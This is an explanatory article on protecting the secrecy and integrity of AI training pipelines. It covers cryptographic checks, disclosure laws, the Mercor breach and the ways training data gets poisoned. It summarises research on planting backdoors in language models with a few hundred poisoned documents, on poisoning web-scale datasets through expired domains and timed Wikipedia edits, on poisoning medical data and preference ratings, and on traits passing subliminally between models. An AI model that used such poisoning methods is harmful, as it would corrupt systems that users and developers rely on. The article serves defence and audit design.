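# Keeping training data and model contents secret while protecting the training pipeline from tampering

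## What is hidden, from whom, and what counts as an uncompromised pipeline

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights using examples, the training data, which for a language model are texts. It has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. It repeats this many times, taking the examples in small groups called batches. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file and knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) can run the model.

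Many developers publish neither their data nor their weights, for reasons ranging from privacy law to trade secrecy. Users of these black-box AI systems see inputs and outputs but not the training data or weights. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) sort releases by how much they disclose. With API-only access, customers send queries to the developer's computers, and outsiders don't get the data, weights or training procedure. An open-weight release discloses the weights and architecture, and an open-training release also discloses the training data and procedure. Only an open-training release lets an outsider with enough money repeat the training. Everyone else has to trust the developer or find other evidence that nobody tampered with the data or the training run.

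### From the first record to the released model

The training pipeline is everything from the creation of the data to the finished weights, including the code, the settings, the machines and the random seeds (starting numbers from which a program derives its seemingly random choices, such as the order of the examples). People or software first collect raw records, and labellers may attach answers or ratings to them. Engineers then remove duplicates and junk, convert the text into numbers, and decide how much of each source to include. They then train the model, often in two phases, with a long one on general text (pretraining) followed by a shorter one on chosen examples (fine-tuning). Finally, they test the model and release either the weights or a service that answers queries.

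*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) covers a longer pipeline, which includes the answers a deployed model gives and the later removal of particular records from the model. The researchers knew of no system that let a user cryptographically check the whole pipeline, from an answer back to the raw data. They identified the step where engineers turn raw data into the final training set as one of the weak points.

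The same objects need both secrecy and integrity. Secrecy means that a named party learns nothing about the data or weights beyond what the arrangement allows. Integrity means that the data and computation are the ones declared and that nobody has altered them. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, points out that ordinary software engineers can test with made-up data, while a model has to learn from real data, so the engineers' workspace contains sensitive material. The code, settings and weights there are also valuable secrets, and an attacker could alter the model by changing them.

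### Four parties and an invented example

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 1,048,576 private records, such as clinic letters, from nine suppliers. Somebody has poisoned 250 of the records, which means writing or changing them so that the model learns something the developer did not intend.

The number 250 is based on an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean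 text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In the invented dataset, the poison is one record in about 4,200. Whether 250 records would be enough there depends on their length, the attack and the training, and the example assumes that they are.

The developer trains the model on computers it rents from a host. An auditor checks the developer's claims about the training on behalf of a hospital that may buy access to the model.

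| Party | What it may want hidden, and from whom | What it could tamper with |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (provides data) | Its records, from the other suppliers, the host, the auditor and sometimes the trainer | Records and labels before delivery: it can poison them, invent them or leave some out |
| Trainer (trains the model) | Weights, code, settings and choice of data, from the other three | The data mix, the training steps, the log of the run, and the model it serves after the audit |
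| Host (owns the computers) | Its security arrangements and its other customers' work, from everyone | Whatever its machines hold unprotected: stored data, running code, weights |
| Auditor (checks the claims) | Its test questions, from the trainer, at least until the trainer has fixed the weights | The verdict: it can pass a bad model or fail a good one |

Actual schemes assign these roles differently. In *ZKPROV* (2025), a scheme for proving which dataset a model learned from, an institution such as a hospital owns and authenticates the data, the model provider supplies the proofs, and the user can pass them to whoever checks them. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) splits the host's role among several servers, so that the data owners need not trust any single one. Parties may also collude. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer and the program recording the training, which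 share the same machines, could work together to forge the record.

The threat depends on who is suspected of tampering. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary poisoning as a case where an outsider corrupts part of the data and the trainer is the defender, with full access to the data and good reason to search them. An outside auditor may instead face a dishonest trainer, who can choose every record, set the weights directly, and ignore any instruction to screen for poison, while the auditor sees neither data nor weights.

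### Three claims about a training run

A hospital that asks whether the training was sound may be asking about any of three things. The first is whether the data are clean, meaning that nobody planted anything in them to make the model misbehave. The second is whether the run used exactly the records on the declared list. The third is whether the computation was the declared one, meaning that this code, with these settings and seeds, turned those records into these weights. Integrity covers the second and third, and an uncompromised pipeline requires all three.

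Each claim can fail while the others hold. In the invented example, the data was poisoned before anyone drew up the list, so the trainer can declare all 1,048,576 records, use exactly those, run exactly the declared code, and still end up with a backdoored model. If the trainer had added 10,000 harmless letters from a tenth supplier without declaring them, the data would be clean but would no longer match the list. An intruder at the host could also edit the weights during the last hour of the run, even if nothing is wrong with the data.

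*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates part of this distinction with a weather report. A suitable system can guarantee that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. The best anyone can do about that is to pick a website with a good reputation. The same limit applies to a supplier's letters, since a system can guarantee that they came from the supplier but can't vouch for their contents.

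In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) pin down the declared data and computation with a signed list. It includes the dataset versions, how the trainer sampled from them, the training scripts, the software libraries, the settings and seeds, the type of processor, and the logs. They tie this list to the exact weights file so that nobody can attach it to a different model. A fingerprint of the finished file would not be enough by itself. The demand for evidence that a particular training process took place comes from earlier work on proof of learning, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

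None of this makes the data clean. Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, and Luck and colleagues show that a model honestly trained on data the provider chose can still mislead an audit. Allen and colleagues note that even exact knowledge of the data is not enough to predict how a model will behave, because the training procedure and the machines also affect it. They also argue that randomness in training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to check weights against a recorded pipeline. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Liu and Sharma built their method on exact replay of training steps and tested it on models of up to two billion weights.

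### Why secrecy makes poison harder to find

An auditor can verify that data are unchanged without reading them, but finding poison usually requires a person or program to examine the records, patterns across them, or their effect on the model. Secrecy limits who may do this, which is the central difficulty of the subject. Rose and colleagues describe the problem in joint training on private data, where the usual screening methods do not directly apply because no one may see another owner's records, which makes a compromised owner more dangerous. Partial remedies, such as checking that hidden inputs obey certain rules, do not stop every kind of poisoning.

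How serious the difficulty is depends on the auditor's access. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditors who may see the training data from those who may not and who also cannot trust the trainer to have followed any prescribed steps. Even with access, an auditor who reads 1,000 of the 1,048,576 letters at random has only about a 21 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and may not recognise it.

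*Truth Serum* (2022) is evidence that secrecy and integrity can fail together, so the choice is not simply how much of one to give up for the other. Its attacks tampered with less than 0.1 per cent of a training set and increased the leakage of other people's data from the trained model by one or two orders of magnitude. One bad supplier could therefore use poisoned data to extract the secrets of the other eight, and the problem is worse where nobody can inspect individual contributions.

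### The building blocks

Cryptography and special hardware can let people check data without reading them, or let a machine compute on data that the machine's owner may not see. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. SHA-256, which is widely used, turns the word "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who recorded a dataset's hash last month can compute it again today and tell whether even one letter has changed. But a hash doesn't reliably hide the data. If a record can only be "positive" or "negative", a snoop can hash both words and see which result matches.

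A commitment closes that gap by mixing in a long random number. A supplier who commits to "positive" publishes a short value computed from the word and the random number, and keeps both secret. The commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the word from the published value. It is also binding, meaning the supplier cannot later find another random number that gives the same value for "negative". To open the commitment, the supplier reveals the word and the number, and anyone can redo the calculation. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer whose model decides claims. The insurer commits to the model during an audit, and customers can later demand proof that the same model handled their claims.

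A supplier can digitally sign its delivery of letters with a private key and publish the matching public key. The trainer uses the public key to check that the delivery came from the holder of the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. The check doesn't detect poisoning by the supplier, which can sign a delivery containing 250 poisoned letters like any other.

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about hidden information is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped. If the balls differ, she is right every time, a property called completeness. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times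 in a row is about one in a million. This property is called soundness. The proof is zero-knowledge because Ben ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. In an audit, the statement might be that the committed weights reach a certain accuracy on the auditor's questions.

Multi-party computation also lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three clinics with 12, 30 and 7 cases of a disease want to know the total. The first splits its 12 into random-looking pieces, say 40, −65 and 37, keeps one and sends one to each of the others, who do the same with their own numbers. Each clinic adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 49, and no clinic has seen another's count. If two of them collude, though, they can subtract their own counts from 49 to get the third. No method of calculating the total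 can prevent this, because the leak comes from the total itself. *SafeNet* (2022) makes the same point about models, noting that the technique protects the data during training but doesn't guarantee anything about what the trained model reveals. Allen and colleagues add that it also doesn't produce a proof that an outsider could check later.

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Most mobile phones contain one, typically to guard the face data that unlock the phone. In the invented example, the training program would run inside an enclave on the host's machine. Before sending the letters, each supplier would ask for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code it is running, and check that this is the code the parties agreed on. The supplier would still have to trust the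 chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

Differential privacy deals with leaks through the result. Suppose a clinic publishes a daily count of patients with some illness. A neighbour who knows that only one new patient registered on Tuesday can learn that patient's diagnosis by seeing the count rise from 41 to 42. If the clinic adds a suitable random amount to each published figure, the neighbour can no longer tell with any confidence whether the true count rose. Applied to training, differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the presence or absence of one record can change the probability of any result. The limit is for one record at a time, so 250 poisoned letters that push the model in the same direction can still move it much further than one could.

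## Deciding what to conceal and what to disclose

Before choosing among these tools, a developer has to decide what to hide, from whom, and for how long. A patient wants to keep a diagnosis secret from nearly everyone for life, whereas an AI laboratory may want to hide its choice of training data only from a few competitors, and only until it releases its next model.

### Reasons for concealment

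Trade secrecy protects a developer from its competitors. In law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Weights are an obvious candidate, since a copy would spare a competitor the cost of training. A list of data sources may be another, because a competitor could buy the same data. Suppliers also have trade secrets, which they sometimes want to keep from AI laboratories. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Brendan Foody, a co-founder of Mercor, explains that companies don't want to hand over data that would help automate large parts of their business. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for the laboratories, gets around this by recruiting former employees of such companies. It pays experts up to $200 an hour to fill out forms and write reports.

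Keeping personal data secret protects the people in the records, who may also want to keep it from the developer but often have no say. According to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Mercor was looking in August 2026 for start-ups that had failed or been acquired, offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their code, Slack chats, emails, Google Drive files and Zoom meetings. The owners of a failed company may have the right to sell its archive, but the archive also holds messages from employees and customers who never expected them to be used to train a language model.

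Contracts can restrict both the supplier and the trainer from sharing training data. A supplier that wants to resell its data may license it on condition that the trainer shows it to nobody else. A trainer may pay extra for a promise that the supplier won't sell the data again. Either clause can keep an auditor from seeing the data unless the contract makes an exception.

Some material would be dangerous in the wrong hands, no matter who owned it. A laboratory might collect working attack programs, or instructions for growing a pathogen, to train a filter that blocks them. Keeping this material secret protects the public, and it has to be kept from most auditors too. Model weights need secrecy for the same reason, because someone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

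A more awkward reason to conceal training data is exposure to copyright claims. Authors and publishers may have a good claim but can't easily bring it without knowing that their work is in the dataset. The sums can be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. When a developer refuses to name its sources, outsiders can't readily tell whether it is protecting a discovery or hiding its use of pirated work.

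Developers also withhold details that might help an attacker, such as how they filter their data. The debate over how much protection this secrecy gives began long before machine learning.

These secrets need protecting for different lengths of time. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, ChinaTalk's investigation of data companies, points out that training material loses value as models improve. A clinic letter stays sensitive for the patient's lifetime, and perhaps for their children's if the illness is hereditary. This affects the choice of encryption, because a thief can copy encrypted letters today and store them until somebody can break the encryption. In December 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #197* that the US government and a group of firms including Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The move matters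 much more for a million clinic letters than for a list of data sources that will be out of date in a year.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to send requests to many different language models, and reached Mercor, one of the companies using the library. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that the security firm Datadog traced a campaign that began on 19 March with Trivy, a security scanner, moved into LiteLLM on 24 March and reached a third package, Telnyx, on 27 March.

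On 30 March Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the claim covered 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* also lists three terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and passports. TechCrunch looked at a sample, which appeared to contain Slack messages, ticketing records and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

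Mercor confirmed much less. Data Phoenix's *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack* reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the company was "one of thousands" affected by the LiteLLM incident and that outside investigators were working on it. She would not say which data the intruders had reached or whether the incident was connected to Lapsus$'s claims. TechInformed noted that Mercor had not confirmed any data theft. The four-terabyte figure is therefore the extortion gang's own, and it is inconsistent. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the gang's website claimed hundreds of gigabytes.

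Mercor's customers acted before the facts were certain. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reported in early April that Meta had stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely. Two sources confirmed this, and others said more laboratories were reconsidering their work with the company. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated and said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Meta had still not resumed work by late July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

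The contractors, whose passports and interviews may be in the files, went to court. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* cites a Wall Street Journal report of at least seven class actions in two weeks. Some of the suits also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the accusations speculative and promised to refute them in court.

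Laboratories guard these made-to-order datasets partly because they are expensive. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter explains that laboratories scraped most of the web many training runs ago, and that specialised material from experts is one large reason models keep improving. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The stolen files were allegedly on sale for $1 million, without exclusivity, so if they contain many finished datasets, a rival could have bought months of work for less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

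The files might also reveal methods. An order for training data shows what a laboratory thinks its model does badly, and the marking scheme shows what the laboratory counts as a good answer. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, the theft very likely exposed clients' sensitive information. Kannegieter is more cautious, probably rightly, because it is still unclear how much of the leak was training data or methods and how much was information about contractors.

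An intruder who can copy a dataset on a supplier's computers may also be able to change it, so after a break-in the buyer has to check for altered data as well as stolen data.

Mercor's business survived the breach. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its pre-breach value, according to Báo Mới's *Bộ 3 tỷ phú trẻ nhất thế giới*.

### Suppliers that also serve rival laboratories

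A laboratory's data can reach a competitor without theft. Much of what data vendors now sell is reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks, a marking scheme scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. ChinaTalk gives the example of a vendor that builds an imitation of PowerPoint and pays consultants and designers to write the marking scheme, so that a model can practise making slides. The first copy is expensive to build, but the vendor can sell a second to a competitor at almost no extra cost.

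In November 2026 ChinaTalk linked nine American vendors to Chinese laboratories, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery. ChinaTalk had seen data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The evidence about the others varies, and EconoTimes cautions in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) that the list does not establish that all nine sold environments.

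ChinaTalk also put the trade at roughly half a billion dollars, but that figure is less reliable than it sounds. Two entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending on all kinds of American data labelling, with no separate amount for environments.

Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports a public quarrel between Mercor and the founders of two other data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI. Mercor's chief executive replied that Chinese customers account for less than 1 per cent of revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Forbes had earlier reported a share of about 2 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, though the two figures may cover different periods. Both are small, but Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants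 more clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by buying an exclusive product, though ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for one. Even then, the vendor keeps what it learned from the work. A vendor that has learned from one client which marking schemes reward the wrong behaviour won't repeat the mistake for the next, and Surge AI advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". Laboratories also worry about who owns a vendor. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, because rival laboratories feared leaks.

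In the invented example, an exclusivity clause could stop the nine suppliers from selling the same letters to a rival, but it would do little to stop them from telling the rival which kinds of letter had proved useless.

### What the law makes developers publish

The EU and California both require developers to describe their training data in public, though neither requires them to publish the data.

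Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Providers must give the size of their data in broad bands, name the large public datasets, and list the websites from which they scraped the most material (the top 10 per cent of domains by volume, with a lighter rule for small companies). For data licensed from publishers, they need to disclose little more than that the licences exist and what types of content they cover. The summary is deliberately vague because the Act calls for one that is broad in scope but protects trade secrets. Providers must also keep a more technical file that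 regulators, but not the public, can demand.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains, developers must post a summary that covers, among other things:

- the sources and owners of the datasets, and their approximate size
- whether they contain personal data or protected works
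- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the collection took place, and what changes the developer made to the data

California's training-data law does not require AI companies to disclose weights, architecture or the full contents of their datasets. It has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state's attorney general has to act through general unfair-competition law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings. She may find the name of a dataset and the dates of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

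Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn California's AB 2013 three days before it took effect. According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The trade-secret argument has some force. SoylentNews reported xAI's claim that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire the same one.

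In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had argued only in general terms and had not shown what set its own datasets apart. Mondaq's commentary adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company can avoid harming itself by posting a summary too vague to help anyone else.

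xAI appealed. California asked the appeal court to uphold the ruling, citing what it called "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI. Meanwhile California can enforce the law against xAI, and no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

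Neither law does much about poisoning. A summary describing clinic letters from nine suppliers would read the same with or without the 250 poisoned letters.

### Whether secrecy makes the pipeline safer

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no harm if the enemy captures it. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay hidden. This is because too many people know how a system works for it to stay secret for long, and replacing the system takes years, while replacing a key takes minutes.

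The developer should not rely on the secrecy of its training dataset for security. Staff at the nine suppliers each know part of the dataset, the developer's engineers know all of it, and nobody can replace a million letters after a leak. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer should assume that attackers know the suppliers, the code and the filtering rules, and build checks that still work. It can then limit secrecy to small things that are easy to replace, such as signing keys, passwords and the auditor's choice of which records to inspect.

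The argument for secrecy is that nobody has a training data filter as strong as the cipher Kerckhoffs could hope for, one that withstands an enemy who knows everything but the key, so any obstacle is worth having. If attackers know that the filter rejects letters with more than 2 per cent unusual characters, they can write poison with 1 per cent. If they have copies of real letters, they can imitate them, and if they know where the data come from, they know where to plant the poison. Without this knowledge they have to guess, and a bad guess may give them away.

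This is a fair argument for hiding filtering rules from strangers, but hiding them doesn't help against a poisoner who works for a supplier and already knows what the letters look like. Hiding the size of the dataset doesn't achieve much either, since in the experiment by Souly and colleagues the same 250 documents worked however much clean text surrounded them. The attackers in the Mercor breach didn't need to know anything about anyone's training data, because they got in through a public library that thousands of companies were using.

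This benefit is modest, and secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) recall that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset behind one of the first successful image generators. The public knows about it only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. Whitmer and Rashkovich use the case to defend AB 2013, but it supports a stronger disclosure requirement, because the kind of summary California requires would probably not have exposed the images.

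An auditor with time to read 1,000 letters will probably see no poisoned ones, but a hundred people who each read a different 1,000 would come across about 24, even if they didn't recognise them all. Patient privacy prevents the developer from recruiting a hundred strangers to read clinic letters, which makes poisoning harder to detect. A developer that hides training records taken from public web pages also gives up those extra readers, with much less justification.

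### A disclosure decision for the invented example

Suppose the developer offers its model to the public in California, so AB 2013 applies. The EU duty probably doesn't apply, because a model trained only on clinic letters is unlikely to count as general-purpose. The developer might divide its information as follows.

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The names of the nine suppliers; "one to two million clinic letters", under licence and containing personal data; the years of collection; a general account of the cleaning; commitments to the dataset and the weights |
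| The auditor, under a confidentiality agreement | Exact numbers of letters from each supplier; the code, settings and seeds; the filtering rules and the letters they rejected; all the letters without patients' names, on a machine from which the auditor cannot copy them |
| Nobody outside the developer and its suppliers | Copies of the letters to take away; the weights; the signing keys; the lists that link letters to patients, which each supplier keeps even from the developer |

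Whether to name the suppliers is the hardest choice in the first row. Rivals would learn whom to approach, and attackers would learn whom to bribe. But the law calls for disclosure of sources and owners, and the names let a patient ask a clinic whether it sold her letters. The commitments are an easier choice because publishing them reveals nothing secret.

The auditor gets the filtering rules because somebody independent has to judge whether they are any good. The auditor also needs access to all the letters, not just a sample, so that it can run its own search programs on them. It can take away the results after a check that they contain no patient's details.

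The host also belongs in the bottom row, but the training runs on its machines, and so far its promise not to look is the only safeguard. The hospital belongs there too, but it will be able to question the model, and the answers may reveal parts of the letters.

All this has to be in the contracts before the first letter arrives, because the developer can't show an auditor data it has promised to keep secret. If one supplier of average size refuses, the developer has to either train without about 116,500 letters or tell the hospital that a ninth of the data has not been independently reviewed.

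## Finding where data creation can be poisoned

Searching for poisoned data requires knowing how it could have got in. It can come from web pages the developer collects, datasets it buys, people it hires to label examples, text that another model wrote, or someone with access to the developer's files and software. An attacker needs different access for each route, and each leaves different traces.

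### Web pages collected by crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them. An attacker needs very little access to poison the data it collects, because anyone can put up a web page or post a comment. It was less clear whether attackers could ensure their material ended up in a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) showed two ways to do this.

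Some image datasets were distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. The compilers left out the pictures for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, so everyone who used a list had to download them again. Some of the addresses belonged to expired domains, and anyone who bought such a domain could replace the pictures. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which were for sale. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets. Earlier attacks had often needed only 0.01 per cent.

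The second involved Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders use periodic copies of the whole site. The copying program visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a malicious edit to just before the program copied the article. The edit would then stay in the copy after volunteers had removed it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

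These figures describe the situation in 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and told Wikipedia about the timing problem. Six of the maintainers began supplying hashes so that users could check their downloads.

Both attacks leave traces. A replaced picture's hash differs from the original's, although the hash also changes when a website resizes the picture. Wikipedia keeps a public history of its edits, including those that volunteers have undone.

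Attackers can also post false material online and wait for a crawler to find it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this with the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They first sorted its sources by how easily a stranger could add false information to them. General web crawls, GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles were among the vulnerable sources, and court opinions, patents and the medical database PubMed were among the stable ones. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, but warned that vandalism of less popular articles might go unnoticed. Most of the medical terms in the Pile came from PubMed, but many came from the open web.

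Alber and colleagues then had a commercial chatbot write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and models with 4 billion weights on 105 billion tokens, replacing some of the real text with the false articles. They had the trained models complete sentences about medical topics and reviewed hundreds of the completions by hand. The larger doses replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the text, but replacing 0.001 per cent was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the 0.001 per cent dose was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, and it increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent.

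That is a modest increase, but ordinary tests would have missed it, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A program that compared the models' answers with a database of medical facts caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Anyone could still have read the articles on the web, but nobody checks billions of pages for bad advice about vaccines.

### Purchased datasets

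To poison a purchased dataset, an attacker has to be the seller, work for the seller, supply it with data, or break into its computers, as somebody did at Mercor. This is harder than posting on a website, but it gives the attacker more control. A crawler may miss a page, or a filter may drop it, whereas a developer that has paid for 100,000 records will probably use most of them.

If each supplier signs its deliveries, the developer can tell which of the nine sent a poisoned letter. But the signature doesn't show who wrote the letter. If the supplier bought its letters from thirty clinics and didn't record which clinic each came from, the developer can't trace the letter past the supplier.

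Developers buy a lot of fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often produce it. An attacker could try to get hired by one of these contractors, though nobody has closely studied how practical that would be. Some poisoned data would be hard to recognise. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make small medical models worse at one chosen subject. Overwriting facts didn't work. Giving the models examples with faulty reasoning did, but only when no correct samples were present.

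Training a model on a dataset and seeing whether the model's scores improve is a poor way for a buyer to detect poison, though it is a good way to tell whether the data are useful. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on poisoned medical data, and its benchmark scores changed little.

### Human labellers and preference ratings

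Labellers often influence a model without writing any of its training text. To train a chatbot, a developer may show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices, and trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. To poison this process, a dishonest labeller needs only an account on the labelling platform and enough tasks to affect the result.

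Souly and colleagues list several earlier experiments of this kind. In one, researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning preference ratings, and later tests also found such attacks feasible. In another, about 100 poisoned instruction-and-answer examples were enough to make a model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. Many of these experiments report only the percentage of poisoned data, so it is hard to say how many dishonest ratings a real attack would need.

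Ratings can be easier to trace than web pages, because the platform records which account gave each rating and when. If five people rate the same pair of answers, the developer can look for someone who keeps disagreeing with the other four. Repeated disagreement doesn't prove dishonesty, since honest people also disagree, especially about medical questions that only one of the five understands. The comparison also won't help if most of the five are working together.

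Secrecy can easily destroy this trace. A labelling company may remove its workers' names before delivering the ratings, to protect their privacy or to stop the client from hiring them directly. If it also removes the account numbers, the developer can no longer tell whether 250 strange ratings came from 250 people or from one. Assigning each worker a random number would hide the names and preserve most of the evidence.

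### Text generated by another model

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. An attacker who controls the writing model, or the instructions it receives, can make it produce poisoned text. Even a careful reader may miss the poison. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that text that looks harmless can still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

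Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeat part of it. Researchers tell a model, called the teacher, that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this filtering removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data in the original experiments. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "owl" more often than a student trained on lists from a teacher without that instruction. Cloud and colleagues reported similar results with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and with harmful tendencies in place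 of a favourite animal.

In the repetition, each teacher produced 30,000 lists, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them after filtering. They trained students with five random seeds. The effect appeared again and was sometimes very large. When the teacher had been told to love Donald Trump, students based on the Chinese model Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control students. But three of the ten animals became less popular with Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers told to love them. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma, and there was almost none in Ministral, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral.

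The trait is very hard to see in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher faithfully reworded existing texts. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when they contradicted the preference.

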